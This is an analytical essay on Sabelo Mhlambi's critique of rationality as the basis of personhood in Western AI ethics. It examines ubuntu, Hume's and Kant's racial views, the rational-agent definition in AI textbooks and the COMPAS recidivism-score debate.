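# Sabelo Mhlambi's critique of rationality as the basis of personhood in Western AI ethics

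## Mhlambi's 2020 paper and its argument in outline

Personhood is the status of counting as a person, with the moral and political standing that goes with it. Western philosophers have often tied that status to rationality, the capacity to reason, while philosophers in sub-Saharan Africa have more often tied it to a person's relations with other people. In *From Rationality to Relationality* (2020), the computer scientist Sabelo Mhlambi applied this contrast to artificial intelligence. He argues that the Western view has always excluded people by race and sex, that it shaped the economies and states of the modern world, and that AI has inherited the result.

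Mhlambi came to the subject as an engineer who had worked for more than a decade on large-scale software and content recommendation systems. He was a Technology and Human Rights Fellow at Harvard Kennedy School's Carr Center for Human Rights Policy from 2018 to 2020, according to BU Today's *Can an Ancient African Philosophy Save Us from AI Bias?* (2021). He also founded Bhala, a startup that applies language technology to African languages, according to Harvard's Berkman Klein Center.

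The paper appeared in the Carr Center's discussion paper series in July 2020. According to the Berkman Klein Center's notice, *From Rationality to Relationality*, it aims to show that the harms of AI are fundamentally violations of personhood as understood in ubuntu, a sub-Saharan African moral philosophy in which one becomes a person through other persons. Connor Wright outlines the argument in *Research summary* (2020), a digest for the Montreal AI Ethics Institute. The paper first traces how rationality became the mark of a person in Western thought, then contrasts this view with ubuntu. It goes on to discuss surveillance and data colonialism, the claim that taking data from people for profit continues the colonial taking of land, labour and resources. It then makes five criticisms of AI and sketches an internet run on ubuntu principles. Someone could accept all of Mhlambi's criticisms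 of rationality and still prefer a different remedy.

Mhlambi's earlier work had a narrower target. In 2019 he published an essay on AI and creation myths, and the passages in the Berkman Klein Center's notice, *God in the image of white men*, are about who gets to lead the discussion of AI ethics and why people from marginalised communities so seldom do. He called the sameness of the recognised experts a myth. That August he spoke to a library congress about ubuntu as a source of guidelines for AI, as recorded in the Berkman Klein Center's *Ethical Implications of AI and Ubuntu as an Intervention* (2019). By February 2020 he had developed a philosophical diagnosis. The abstract of his Toronto lecture, *The Moral Limitations of Rationality and Their Implications for the Ethics of AI* (2020), traces AI to the premise that computers could be like humans, "rational and autonomous", and blames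 that picture of the person for much that followed. Mhlambi therefore seems to have objected to unequal power first and developed his theory of personhood later to explain it.

### What "person" and "rationality" can mean

The question "What is a person?" can be about kinds, moral standing or character. The first sense concerns the features that make something a person and not a stone, a dog or a corporation. The second concerns whose interests count for their own sake and who holds rights. Wareham uses "person" in this second sense in *Artificial Intelligence and African Conceptions of Personhood*, when he asks whether an AI system could ever have the high moral status that people attribute to humans. The third concerns who has lived up to an ideal of how a person should live. English speakers ask the question in this sense less often, but they appeal to the ideal when they tell a callous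 official to "be a human being about it."

Someone can count as a person in one sense but not in another. A newborn cannot yet reason, which is a problem for a theory that defines persons by their ability to reason, but hardly anyone doubts that a newborn has moral standing. A torturer reasons perfectly well and has a right to a fair trial, but has failed badly as a person in the sense of character.

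Mhlambi's paper opens by asking for "the measure of personhood", a phrase broad enough to cover all of these. His charge of exclusion, though, is about standing. He writes of people shut out from "full person status" and from economic, political and social life. The claim that "persons are rational beings" is about what kind of being a person is, and it leads to this exclusion only with two further premises. One is that standing depends on having rationality, or on how much of it one has. The other is that some groups have less of it. A defender of the Western tradition can keep the claim about kinds and reject either premise.

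"Rationality" has two senses. It can mean the ability to weigh reasons, draw inferences and judge what is worth doing. In economics and engineering, it often means something narrower, the efficient pursuit of a goal, whatever the goal is. A program that ranks loan applicants to minimise defaults may be very rational in this narrower sense without needing any ability to judge whether the ranking is fair. AI textbooks use the narrower sense when they describe a "rational agent".

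Mhlambi's criticisms concern both rationality as the capacity to reason and rationality as efficient optimisation. The Toronto abstract addresses the first, since it is about machines that match or surpass human thinking. In a 2020 interview with David Weinberger, his concern was closer to efficiency. *The State of AI Ethics Report (June 2020)* summarises him as objecting to systems that optimise for it at the expense of people and communities, and in the Berkman Klein Center's *Q&A* notice he defends building AI slowly so that those affected can reach consensus. If Western philosophers prized the capacity to reason and AI engineers prize efficient optimisation, the engineers have not obviously inherited anything from the philosophers. The argument needs a link between them beyond the shared word "rationality".

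Mhlambi does not reject reason itself. Accel AI's *Introduction to Ubuntu Collectivism Theory Applied to AI Ethics* (2022) quotes him as writing that rationality is "a product of relationality". Relationality is the view that people become persons through their relations with others, not through a capacity each has alone. He puts the point in terms of logic, as many consistent formal systems connected with one another. Logic alone does not support this, since a formal system can be consistent even if there are no others. The claim is more plausible when applied to people, because children learn to reason from others and adults find their mistakes when others object.

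### The person in ubuntu

Ubuntu's central saying, "umuntu ngumuntu ngabantu", means that a person is a person through other persons. Mhlambi divides the word "ubuntu" into "ubu", a state of being and becoming, and "ntu", which he connects with continuously becoming a person. As Wright explains this account, personhood is a state that someone maintains by serving the community, whereas the Western view treats it as a quality the individual simply has. Because it is a state, people can lose it. Someone who damages social progress, social harmony or human dignity becomes "akumuntu lowo", not a person, and can regain the status by mending the relations they have harmed. The philosopher Michael Onyebuchi Eze, in the Blog of the APA's *Genealogies of Philosophy* (2021), says that neither individual rights nor the community is prior to the other, and that the community owes respect to the individual's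 dignity.

The idea that people can forfeit personhood conflicts with Mhlambi's demand, quoted in Accel AI's *Comparative analysis*, that personhood "must be extended to all human beings", if the word has the same sense in both claims. The two are consistent if every human being has moral standing and the wrongdoer loses only personhood as an ideal of character. Wright says that the offender remains a person biologically, but this doesn't settle whether the offender keeps moral standing. Mhlambi's own list of the individual's duties supports this reading better, because it includes affirming the dignity of all, which would make little sense if offenders had no dignity left to affirm. The other reading would create a serious problem for Mhlambi, since a community that could strip people of moral standing for bad conduct would also have a test for excluding people, based on conduct instead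 of reason.

Ubuntu and the Western view are not necessarily rivals. "Persons are beings that can reason" and "one becomes a full person by treating others well" can both be true if the first is about kinds of being and the second is about character. They conflict only if each is meant to settle who has moral standing. Kinfe Yilma of the University of Leeds questions the usual assumption in this literature that ubuntu is a pan-African system with norms clear enough to guide AI ethics. This is a problem for Mhlambi's proposed remedy but doesn't affect the critique of rationality.

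### The critique in five premises

The outline below is a reconstruction based on the paper's published abstract. The abstract is written in continuous prose, so the numbering and the divisions between steps are not Mhlambi's.

1. Western thought made rationality the mark of a person.
2. Europeans and their descendants used that mark to deny full personhood to colonised peoples and to women.
3. The markets, states and social hierarchies that took shape in this way persist.
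4. AI takes over both the view of the person and the data that these institutions produce.
5. AI therefore repeats the dehumanisation, and its apparent rationality hides the fact.

The last item is partly a conclusion and partly a new claim about concealment. The "therefore" is loose, because the premises could all be true and a particular system could still turn out harmless. Mhlambi writes that it is "unsurprising" that the AI industry reproduces these dehumanisations, wording that suits an explanation rather than a proof.

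Much of the conclusion would follow without any theory of personhood. If present institutions are unequal and AI systems learn from their records, the systems will tend to repeat the inequality. Many critics of biased data make only this argument. The claims about personhood add a reason to think that better data would not be enough. Suppose a lender's records contained no trace of past discrimination. The philosophical part of the argument supports the conclusion if the lender's software still wrongs applicants by treating each as an isolated bundle of attributes to score, and is only historical background if it doesn't.

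The claim that the West made rationality the mark of a person is about the history of ideas, but it also raises the conceptual question of which sense of "person" the philosophers had in mind. Evidence of influential Western traditions that put something else at the centre would count against it, and some exists. Dorothea Gädeke, writing on ubuntu and republican political theory, notes that relational approaches to ethics include feminist and possibly Marxist and Christian ones as well as African and Chinese ones. *Against Relationality* (2023) makes a similar point against Abeba Birhane, a researcher who has made a parallel case against rationalism in AI. It argues that her own relational method draws heavily on the Western sources she blames. This evidence shows that Western thought is not uniform, but rationalism could still be the dominant view, and Mhlambi's phrase is "the traditional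 Western view". A critic would have to show that relational ideas shaped law and government as much as rationalist ones did.

The premise about exclusion contains more than one historical claim. The first is that prominent European thinkers ranked peoples and sexes by their supposed powers of reason, which readers can check in those thinkers' texts. The second, that the ranking made a difference, is harder to establish. Slave owners and colonial companies wanted labour and land and might have taken both under any theory of the person, in which case the appeal to reason was a pretext. Mhlambi's wording leaves this possibility open. In a passage that Accel AI quotes, he writes of the "weaponization" of rationality under a veil of benevolence, and people use weapons for purposes they already have. He told BU Today after the paper came out that the idea of the rational European served to deny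 that Africans and indigenous people were also rational. That sounds like an objection to applying the test of rationality falsely, rather than to the test itself.

The claim that the resulting order persists is both a historical claim about causes and an empirical one about the present. In the abstract, Mhlambi argues that free markets rested on colonialism's forced markets, that modern individualism spread through coloniality (the patterns of power and knowledge set up under colonial rule that outlast it), and that racism and sexism became institutions. In the 2021 interview, he explained forced markets as the dispossession of Africans and Asians, whom the colonial powers then compelled to take part in economies designed for Western benefit. According to Accel AI's page-by-page account, the paper also offers a mechanism in which individualism justifies inequality, unequal power then blocks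 upward mobility, the gap widens, and those in power protect their private interests until politics becomes unstable. Each link can be tested. Evidence that today's gaps follow recent policy more closely than colonial history would weaken the premise, as would cases in which individualist societies narrowed such gaps and kept them narrow.

The claim that AI inherits its data's biases is empirical, and researchers can check it one system at a time. A system whose unequal errors came from a faulty sensor would not be an example of this inheritance. The claim that AI also inherits a view of the person is both conceptual and historical. The Toronto abstract proposes a line of descent from the logic machines of the medieval philosopher Ramon Lull through Alan Turing's "thinking machines" to modern AI. Even if this history is correct, it would show only where the ambition came from. If engineers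 can define and build their systems without any view of what a person is, current practice may depend little on these earlier ideas.

The claim that AI repeats the dehumanisation is empirical where it predicts worse treatment for particular groups. The paper makes this claim specific through five criticisms of automated decision-making systems, which make or influence decisions about people, such as those on loans, jobs or criminal sentences. As Accel AI lists them, the criticisms are that marginalised communities have no part in designing or funding the systems, that bias enters through the data and the choice of features, that the systems worsen imbalances of power, that trade in people's digital selves dehumanises them, and that few people hold the resources for building such systems. Audits could test the criticism about bias, and a finding that automated decisions treated the affected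 groups better than the human decisions they replaced would be evidence against it. Whether selling someone's data is dehumanising depends on a view of what a person is, which an audit could not settle, and a reader who does not share Mhlambi's view may consider the sale merely unfair.

Mhlambi holds that the "perceived rationality of machines" obscures how machine learning copies discriminatory patterns and makes systematic inequality's part in the harm seem smaller. This is a psychological claim, and it is true only if judges, lenders and the public credit a machine's output with an impartiality they would not grant a human official. If they distrusted software as readily as they distrust people, the discrimination might be just as bad, but the appearance of reason would not be hiding it.

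## Rationality as the test of who counts as a person

In the 2021 interview with BU Today, Mhlambi said the West's claims to reason rested on contradictions. Free trade relied on forced markets, the West denied that colonised people could reason, and Americans proclaimed liberty while they kept slaves. He said the philosophy of rationality as personhood was "flawed from the start by irrationality".

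These contrasts need different kinds of evidence. Nobody disputes that the early American republic combined a bill of rights with slavery. Mhlambi's claim that forced markets "sustained" the free ones is causal. The historian Eric Williams argued in *Capitalism and Slavery* (1944) that profits from slavery helped to pay for British industrialisation, and economic historians still disagree about how much they contributed. The claim that philosophers denied some people's capacity for reason is easier to check, because they did so in print.

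Mhlambi himself appeals to reason when he criticizes slaveholders' contradictions. Someone who thought rationality unimportant would have little cause to object to inconsistency.

### Hume and Kant on race

The Scottish philosopher David Hume published the essay "Of National Characters" in 1748. Qu (2025), in *Hume's Cultural Bigotry*, quotes its notorious footnote, in which Hume suspects black people "to be naturally inferior to the whites". As evidence, he claims that they have produced no manufactures, arts, sciences or eminent individuals. He compares one possible counterexample, a learned man in Jamaica, to a parrot. Scholars usually identify the man as Francis Williams, who wrote Latin verse. An earlier wording of the footnote, which the website Theories of Race reproduces, extended the suspicion to "all the other species of men".

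The body of the essay, in Econlib's *Essays, Moral, Political, and Literary*, is prejudiced in a different way. Hume says there is some reason to think that peoples of the tropics and the far north are "incapable of all the higher attainments of the human mind". He then suggests that poverty in the north and indolence in the south might explain the difference without appeal to climate. The essay as a whole explains national character by government, wealth and contact with neighbours. Hume proposes an original difference in nature between races only in the footnote. Qu argues that this proposal breaks Hume's own rules of reasoning, because it generalises rashly and adds an unnecessary cause.

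Hume's footnote is good evidence that a leading European thinker ranked peoples by intellect. It is weaker evidence for Mhlambi's premise about personhood, because Hume does not say there that lesser intellect means lesser moral standing. Hume is also an awkward example of a rationalist, because he held that morality rests on sentiment. He explained shared character through sympathy, the process by which people catch one another's feelings, so a philosopher can evidently give human relations a central place and still rank the races.

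Immanuel Kant fits the premise better. According to *Philosophical racism and ubuntu* (Maris, 2020), Kant's essays on race from the 1770s and 1780s rank four races by rationality, with whites at the top, and treat Native Americans and especially black people as suited to slavery. In *Ubu-ntu ethics in dialogue with Kant's deontic ethics* (2021), the South African philosopher Mogobe Ramose quotes Kant calling a man's black skin "a clear proof that what he said was stupid" and remarking that a woman with a head full of Greek might as well have a beard.

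The most useful of these passages is about marriage. Kant says that the law may give a husband command over his wife because of "the natural superiority of the husband's faculties". He uses a difference in mental powers to justify a difference in legal power, which Hume's footnote does not do. Kant adds that the arrangement is compatible with the couple's natural equality.

The philosopher Pauline Kleingeld argues that Kant changed his mind about race in the 1790s, when he condemned the seizure of inhabited lands without the inhabitants' consent. Ramose accepts this account and treats the later Kant as a partner in dialogue. Lu-Adler (2022), in *Kant and Slavery*, rejects it and maintains that Kant never became a racial egalitarian. The passage on marriage comes from Kant's legal philosophy of 1797, one of the works Kleingeld relies on. Even if Kant had changed his views on race by then,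 he still used unequal faculties to justify unequal power between the sexes.

Zakiyyah Iman Jackson questions whether "denial" is the right word. In *Becoming Human* (Philosophy World Democracy, 2021), an extract from her book on race and animality, she argues that Hume, Kant, Hegel and Jefferson all classed Africans as human, but as a degraded kind of human, close to animals. Mhlambi's phrase "full person status" is compatible with this, since people can be excluded from full status and still hold a lesser one. But Jackson's argument makes the remedy harder, because if slaveholders could recognise people as human and enslave them anyway, admitting everyone to the category of persons will not secure equal treatment.

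### Ramose's argument and the liberal reply

Ramose set out much of this history two decades before Mhlambi, in *African Philosophy Through Ubuntu* (1999). As Maris reconstructs the argument, it begins with Aristotle, who defined man as a rational animal and considered non-Greek "barbarians" irrational and so fit for slavery. Early modern writers reused this doctrine to defend colonial slavery. Enlightenment philosophers then declared that all human beings, as rational persons, have a natural right to freedom, but according to Ramose they had only Western Europeans in mind.

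This explains how people could profess universal rights and practise conquest without noticing a conflict. They could sincerely believe that every rational being has a right to freedom and still exclude Africans, because they also accepted a separate factual claim, that Africans are not rational beings. Ramose thinks this claim persisted after the empires ended. In his view, the descendants of colonised people still live with the conviction that "rational animal" did not refer to Africans, and many people still assume that Africa cannot produce philosophy.

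Maris defends liberalism against Ramose, using John Locke as the test case. Locke held that everyone has a natural right to freedom, yet he owned shares in the company that held England's slave-trading monopoly and helped to write a constitution for Carolina that gave freemen absolute power over their slaves. Maris does not excuse him, but argues that Ramose has confused how a theory arose with whether it is justified. For Maris, Locke's conduct no more counts against the principle of equal freedom than Newton's interest in alchemy counts against his physics. Later liberals used that principle to correct Locke, and both John Rawls's theory of justice and the Universal Declaration of Human Rights rule out slavery.

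Maris is right that misuse does not refute a concept, since people have also misused "justice" and "health". But this reply does not undermine Mhlambi's third premise, which is about institutions, because correcting a theory does not return land or redistribute wealth. The philosopher Charles Mills made a related point when he described the social contract as in fact a racial contract.

A better answer to Maris is to treat the history as evidence of how the test works in practice. Maris says that women disproved the prejudice against them once they had the chance to study. But that puts the burden of proof on the people whom the test excludes, and lets those who exclude them judge the proof. Jacobus Capitein, born in West Africa and enslaved as a child, completed a Latin dissertation at Leiden in 1741, at the age of 24, defending slavery as compatible with Christian freedom. Hume's essay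 appeared seven years later, and in the footnote he dismissed another learned black man as a mimic. Reasoning ability is hard to observe and easy to deny, and the people judging it often had a financial interest in denying it. That is a reason not to make anyone's rights depend on passing the test, even if the standard is correct in theory, and to be wary of any other standard that the powerful would apply.

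### A misapplied test or a mistaken one

The history can support two different criticisms. The first is that rationality was a sound test but Europeans applied it dishonestly. On this view, Africans and women could reason and should have had full standing, so the remedy is fairer judges. The second is that rationality was the wrong test and needs replacing, because it would have wronged people even if applied honestly.

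Mhlambi's remark to BU Today that Africans and indigenous people "were also rational" supports the charge that the test was misapplied. So does much of Ramose's writing, which blames a "narrow interpretation" of Aristotle's definition and describes reason as a court of appeal against arbitrariness. *Out of Africa*, an article in the journal *Radical Philosophy*, attributes a similar view to the Ghanaian philosopher Kwasi Wiredu, for whom "reason is without colour".

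In the same interview, though, Mhlambi says that under ubuntu being a rational, thinking being is "not enough" to make someone a person. His turn to relationality depends on the claim that the rationality test itself is mistaken, which the historical record cannot establish. Whenever Europeans judged a capable person irrational, they misapplied the test, and a defender of the test can condemn every such case.

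He takes a milder position in the abstract of his University of Toronto lecture, on the *Ethics of AI in Context* page, where he writes that rationality without the context that comes from knowing other people "leads to discriminatory effects". On this view, reason is incomplete rather than wrong. A magistrate who knew the defendants' neighbourhood, for example, would presumably reason better about them. This is a plausible view of good judgment, but not an account of who has moral standing.

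A better argument that the test is mistaken does not depend on history. Newborns cannot reason, and some people with severe cognitive disabilities never will. If moral standing required the ability to reason, these people would have no standing of their own, and cruelty to them would be wrong only because it upset someone else. Almost nobody accepts this, so standing cannot require the ability to reason. The more honestly and accurately examiners applied the test, the more reliably they would exclude these people.

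Defenders of the test can reply that the potential to reason is enough, which covers the newborn but not someone whose disability is permanent. They can also say that it is enough to belong to a kind whose typical members reason. That covers everyone, but it replaces the individual's own rationality with membership of the human species. Rawls proposed that moral personality is a threshold, so that everyone above it counts equally however well they reason. His proposal rules out the rankings of Hume and Kant, but it leaves open what people below the threshold are owed.

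The test's weakness is that it treats reason as necessary for personhood. Treating reason as sufficient is much safer, and people whom the law excluded often needed nothing more to argue for their inclusion. In *A Vindication of the Rights of Woman* (1792), Mary Wollstonecraft argued that women share the capacity for reason and are therefore entitled to the rights that men claim because of it. She blamed women's apparent weakness on bad education. Her case is an objection to Mhlambi because her main argument against women's exclusion was the same idea that he blames for it.

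Wollstonecraft believed that reason raises human beings above other animals, so she was not only using terms her opponents already accepted. But her argument protects only those who can reason. She challenged legislators to prove that women lacked reason before excluding them, which does nothing for a person who could be proved to lack it. Her argument still supports including everyone who can reason, and including everyone else requires another basis. Mhlambi could accept this without giving up anything he says about relationships.

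Mhlambi would also have a reason to welcome it. A sharp contrast between a rational West and a relational Africa comes close to an old colonial stereotype. *Contemporary African Philosophy* quotes the Senegalese poet and statesman Léopold Senghor, who placed the "discursive reason" of Europeans and the "intuitive reason" of Africans at opposite extremes. The Beninese philosopher Paulin Hountondji objected to the wider genre of writing that attributes a collective philosophy to whole African peoples. *The African intellectual* reports that he accused it of repeating the caricature of Africans as a herd unable to think as individuals, and that his critics called him a Western stooge. Mhlambi avoids the stereotype as long as he holds, as he did in 2020, that rationality grows out of relationships. On that view, Africans have the same capacity for reason as Europeans, who have misunderstood where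 it comes from.

### Whether rationality caused the exclusion or excused it

Mhlambi's statements differ on whether the view of rationality as the essence of personhood shaped Western economies or served to justify them. In the 2020 abstract, he writes that this view "has shaped Western economic structures". In an interview for Stanford HAI's *The Movement to Decolonize AI* (2022), he says instead that colonisation was a financial decision and that "racism arose to justify economic greed" once Europeans saw a chance to profit from Africa's resources. He adds that Europeans had earlier defended conquest as God's will, and that rationality replaced this justification when Western philosophy moved away from religion.

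The sequence of events favours the 2022 version. Ramose describes how Pope Nicholas V authorised Portugal in 1455 to conquer "all Saracens and pagans" and hold them in perpetual slavery. He did so on religious grounds, some three centuries before Hume and Kant wrote about race. In the following century Pope Paul III issued the bull *Sublimis Deus*, which Ramose quotes as declaring that all men are rational animals. This partly served to justify the missionaries' presence, since they could not convert creatures without reason. If the denial of rationality had been driving conquest, a papal declaration to the contrary should have slowed it, but both conquest and the slave trade continued. Bartolomé de las Casas, the Spanish friar who defended the rationality of Native Americans, at first supported petitions to bring in black slaves to replace them, and later wrote with remorse of his blindness.

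Greed explains the exclusion of women less well than it explains racism. Aristotle ranked women below men in reason long before any European company traded in Africa. The 2022 interview's account of racism would need a separate account of sexism, which the interview does not offer.

If rationality was mainly an excuse for greed, a new concept of the person will do less than Mhlambi's 2020 paper suggests. People acting from greed turned to rationality to justify themselves when religion lost its authority, and they could find another justification if rationality lost its authority too. For example, a trading company could use the language of harmony and mutual dependence to present the seizure of a harbour as bringing an isolated people into the human family.

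An excuse that did not start the slave trade could still have helped to prolong it. Slavery depended on legislators, judges and investors, many of whom wanted to think of themselves as decent. Jackson notes that defenders of slavery had to justify it more as abolitionists scrutinized it in the eighteenth and nineteenth centuries, and that they relied heavily on the supposed animality of Africans. Discrediting such an idea is worth doing because it makes exploitation harder to defend, but it works only alongside changes in law and ownership.

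In a later interview with Stanford HAI, Mhlambi raises the possibility of breaking up large technology corporations, changing the economic system, or African countries cutting off the big foreign firms and building their own. None of these proposals requires a theory of personhood, and neither does his account of how colonial inequality persists. He says that after independence, foreign companies went on extracting raw materials from African countries and selling finished goods back to them, so the countries kept economies based on unskilled labour. This account supports the premise that the colonial order persists, but attributes it more to trade and ownership than to beliefs about who can reason.

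### Exclusion by relational tests

A relational test can also exclude people. Wright reports that offenders can lose their personhood under ubuntu, and Maris finds a similar exclusion in Ramose's account of tradition, in which a human being who has not yet been initiated is only an "it". The philosophers Bernard Matolino and Wenceslaus Kwindingwi, whom Maris also discusses, say that the close-knit communities in which ubuntu arose are "notorious for their dislike for outsiders", so a stranger could fail a relational test without having done anything wrong.

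Ramose has the best reply to the charge about offenders. Speakers of Sesotho say "gase motho", literally "she or he is not a human being", of someone who behaves badly. Ramose takes the phrase as a metaphor for an ethical, social and legal judgment of conduct, since saying it does not change anyone's biology and the literal reading would be absurd. Mbatha (2025), in *Afro-communitarianism and the category mistake charge*, likewise describes the traditional communitarian view of personhood as mostly about moral achievement. Critics accuse this view of a category mistake.

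This reply leaves Mhlambi without a replacement for rationality as the test of moral standing, because whether someone has achieved good character is a different question from whether they have moral standing. Mhlambi therefore needs another basis for the moral standing of every human being, and ubuntu's duties to others would presuppose that basis.

The philosopher Thaddeus Metz's modernised version of ubuntu, as Maris describes it, grounds human dignity in the capacity to identify with others and to care about how their lives go. Strangers and criminals have this capacity, whether or not they use it. But a newborn does not have it yet, and someone with a profound cognitive disability may never have it, so this account faces the same difficulty as rationality. Metz could widen it to include the capacity to receive care. Other relational theories are more open to this objection. The Blog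 of the APA's *What We Talk About When We Talk About Personhood* (2024) reviews a book by Anthony Oyowe, who makes personhood depend on both incorporation into a society and deliberative rationality, and so excludes anyone the rationality test excludes.

Nhemachena, Hlabangane and Kaundjua (2020), in *Relationality or Hospitality in Twenty-First Century Research?*, object to relationality from within African thought. They argue that colonisers treated Africans as indistinct from animals and lacking autonomy, and that recent theories are similarly insulting when they replace the boundaries between humans, animals and machines with networks of relations. They say these theories also make it easier to extract data from Africans without consent. They read ubuntu (*hunhu* in Shona) as a humanism that sets people apart from animals and machines, and they cite a Shona saying about having ideas of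 one's own even while taking advice. They prefer the term hospitality, because a host must first have a home and the right to decide who enters it.

The article's argument about distinctiveness does not depend on its far-fetched parts, such as its warnings about remotely controlled nanobots in African brains. The argument is directed mainly at theories that give relations priority over the things they connect. But Mhlambi is mostly concerned with relations between persons, which require distinct people. The objection has more force where he extends relationality to nature, or where Wright, summarising him, considers whether a machine could become a person by serving its community. People whose colonisers classed them with animals and tools have good reason to ask there what would still set them apart from either.

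## AI as an artificial rational agent

Mhlambi argues that engineers modelled AI on a view of the person as a reasoner, that the data they use carry past exclusion into new decisions, and that people defer to those decisions because machines seem rational. Each claim could be true even if the other two were false.

### The textbook definition

Stuart Russell's *If We Succeed* (2022) defines an agent as an entity that perceives and acts, which covers humans, robots, corporations, nations and even thermostats. According to *Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents* (2025), a leading AI textbook by Russell and Peter Norvig calls an agent rational if it seeks the best outcome, or the best expected outcome.

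"Expected" here refers to an average. For each available action, the designer lists the possible outcomes, scores each one by how desirable it is (its utility), and weights the scores by how likely the outcomes are. The rational action has the highest weighted average:

best action = the d that maximises Σ P(ω | d) × u(ω)

Here d is an action, ω is a possible outcome, P(ω | d) is the probability of that outcome if the agent takes the action, and u(ω) is the outcome's utility.

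*One-Off Decisions*, a section of David Poole and Alan Mackworth's AI textbook, applies the formula to a delivery robot. The robot has a 20% chance of falling down the stairs if it takes the short way to the mail room and a 1% chance if it takes the long way. Pads would soften a fall but add weight. The last column below is a variation not in the textbook. Someone might be standing on the stairs, so the designer subtracts 50 points from every outcome in which the robot falls.

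| Choice | Expected utility in the textbook | With 50 points off for a fall |
|---|---|---|
| Short way, pads | 0.2 × 35 + 0.8 × 95 = 83 | 73 |
| Short way, no pads | 0.2 × 3 + 0.8 × 100 = 80.6 | 70.6 |
| Long way, no pads | 0.01 × 0 + 0.99 × 80 = 79.2 | 78.7 |
| Long way, pads | 0.01 × 30 + 0.99 × 75 = 74.55 | 74.05 |

In the textbook version, the robot should wear pads and take the short way. Once the designer takes the person on the stairs into account, it should take the long way without pads. Both choices are rational under the definition, which treats the utilities as given. Poole and Mackworth make the same point about aircraft, where people may hope that the aim is safety but the utility is often a company's profit, with accidents counted as a cost. Mhlambi's complaint about systems that optimise for efficiency to people's detriment is therefore about who chooses the utilities.

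### The view of the person behind AI

The history of the definition partly supports Mhlambi's critique. Russell traces the definition to Aristotle's remark that people deliberate about means, not ends. In the seventeenth century Antoine Arnauld added probabilities, and in the eighteenth Daniel Bernoulli replaced money with utility. In the twentieth century John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern showed that anyone whose preferences satisfy certain consistency rules can be described as maximising expected utility. Some early AI researchers tried to emulate human thinking, but Russell says that rationality "won out".

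Russell also said in his Reith Lecture that AI "borrowed" this standard from a definition of human intelligence that was widely accepted in the 1950s (quoted in McCarty, *tracking an unattributed quotation*, 2021). That definition held that humans are intelligent to the extent that their actions can be expected to achieve their objectives. In *Universal Intelligence* (2007), Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter similarly distilled ten definitions of human intelligence into the ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments, then built a formal measure for machines on the result.

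But these researchers borrowed a view of intelligence, not a view of who has moral standing. Aristotle appears in both histories, but Ramose blames the doctrine of man as a rational animal, while Russell cites a passage about choosing means to an end. An engineer can use the idea of choosing means to an end without believing that doctrine, just as people can call a thermostat an agent without thinking it has rights.

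One could also object that the definition is only an engineering standard. Russell and Norvig favour it because it is mathematically precise, and designers can often prove that a system meets it. They say such proofs are largely impossible when the goal is to imitate human behaviour or thought. On this account, the rational-agent approach succeeded partly because it does not use people as its model.

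Mhlambi partly answers this in the 2020 abstract, writing that rationality designates "how humans, and now machines, should model and approach the world". Such a standard can carry assumptions that its users never meant as a theory of persons. In the robot example, the person on the stairs appears in the formula only as a deduction that the designer chose. The designer can make the deduction larger, but the formula gives that person no say in its size.

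Russell also criticises fixed objectives, but on engineering grounds, without any theory of personhood. He argues that they become untenable in real-world use because nobody can specify them completely and correctly, and he proposes machines that remain uncertain about what people want and so defer to them. Mhlambi would probably want more than this, since a machine could learn each person's preferences without the community reaching a consensus.

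The other difficulty is that many AI systems imitate people instead of calculating the best action. Engineers trained the language model GPT-3 to predict the next word in a text. The linguist Emily Bender argues against treating language models as minds in her lecture *Resisting Dehumanization in the Age of "AI"* (2025). She stresses that their only input is the form of language, whereas children learn language in socially rich interactions. Mhlambi's abstract refers to machine learning's "uncritical imitation of discriminatory patterns", which hardly fits the Western ideal of a reasoner.

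The two descriptions are consistent if engineers aimed for rationality and the public sees it in systems that actually imitate. Mhlambi's phrase "perceived rationality" suggests this reading. But on this reading, the fault is too little reasoning, because a critical reasoner would notice a discriminatory pattern and reject it.

The objection from imitation is also weaker than it was in 2020. Developers now usually train a model on human text and then use reinforcement learning, which rewards it for answers that people prefer or for completing a task. Many companies run the resulting models as agents, which combine imitation with the pursuit of objectives. However, according to the Berkman Klein Center's notice, Mhlambi's paper focuses particularly on automated decision-making systems, many of which are not agents. For example, a criminal risk score estimates a probability, and a judge decides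 what to do.

### Past exclusion in the data

Mhlambi gave BU Today the example of AI systems that inaccurately rate African Americans as more likely than white people to reoffend. Mhlambi did not name a system, but the description fits COMPAS, a risk assessment tool from Northpointe, since renamed Equivant. In *Machine Bias* (2016), Julia Angwin and colleagues at the news organisation ProPublica compared the COMPAS scores of more than 7,000 people arrested in Broward County, Florida, in 2013 and 2014 with whether they were charged with new crimes over the next two years.

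Among defendants who did not reoffend in that period, COMPAS had given a medium or high risk score to 44.9% of black defendants and 23.5% of white defendants. Among those who did reoffend, it had rated 47.7% of white defendants and 28.0% of black defendants as low risk. These figures are a decade old and come from one county, but they remain the best-known evidence for the kind of harm Mhlambi describes.

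Mhlambi's explanation, that biased judges decided the earlier sentences, is at best indirect. Northpointe designed the recidivism score to predict new arrests, and ProPublica judged it against new arrests that led to charges. Neither used the severity of past sentences as the outcome. Sentences could still have some influence, because the COMPAS questionnaire asks about previous jail and prison terms, and a prison term can make someone more likely to return to crime.

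Policing is a better explanation. The American Civil Liberties Union reported in 2013 that black Americans were almost four times as likely as white Americans to be arrested for possessing marijuana, although the two groups used it at similar rates. A tool that predicts arrests will reproduce such a difference even if every judge is fair. *The Accuracy, Fairness, and Limits of Predicting Recidivism* (2018), by Julia Dressel and Hany Farid, further supports this explanation. They gave untrained volunteers short descriptions of Broward County defendants that included age, sex and criminal history but not race. The volunteers wrongly predicted reoffending for 37% of the black defendants who did not reoffend and 27% of the white defendants who did not, so the criminal records were enough to produce a gap without software.

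Northpointe replied to ProPublica that its scores meant the same thing for both groups. Of the defendants with a medium or high score, 63% of the black defendants and 59% of the white ones went on to reoffend. Both sides had their arithmetic right. The statistician Alexandra Chouldechova showed why in *Fair Prediction with Disparate Impact* (2017), using an identity that holds for any such tool:

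false positive rate = p/(1 − p) × (1 − v)/v × (1 − m)

Here p is the share of the group that reoffends, v is the share of those rated high risk who reoffend, and m is the share of reoffenders whom the tool misses. In ProPublica's data, p was about 51% for black defendants and 39% for white defendants. Suppose v were 60% for both groups, which would be equal treatment in Northpointe's sense, and m were 30% for both. The false positive rate would be about 49% for black defendants and 30% for white defendants. As long as p differs between the groups, no imperfect tool can equalise v, m and the false positive rate.

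Which measure matters depends on how the score is used. A judge who wants to know what a high score means will care about v. A defendant who is not going to reoffend will care about the false positive rate, because it is the chance of being wrongly treated as dangerous. If a high score can lead to jail, the false positive rate seems more important. Northpointe's defence also relies on arrests to measure crime, so any bias in policing affects it too.

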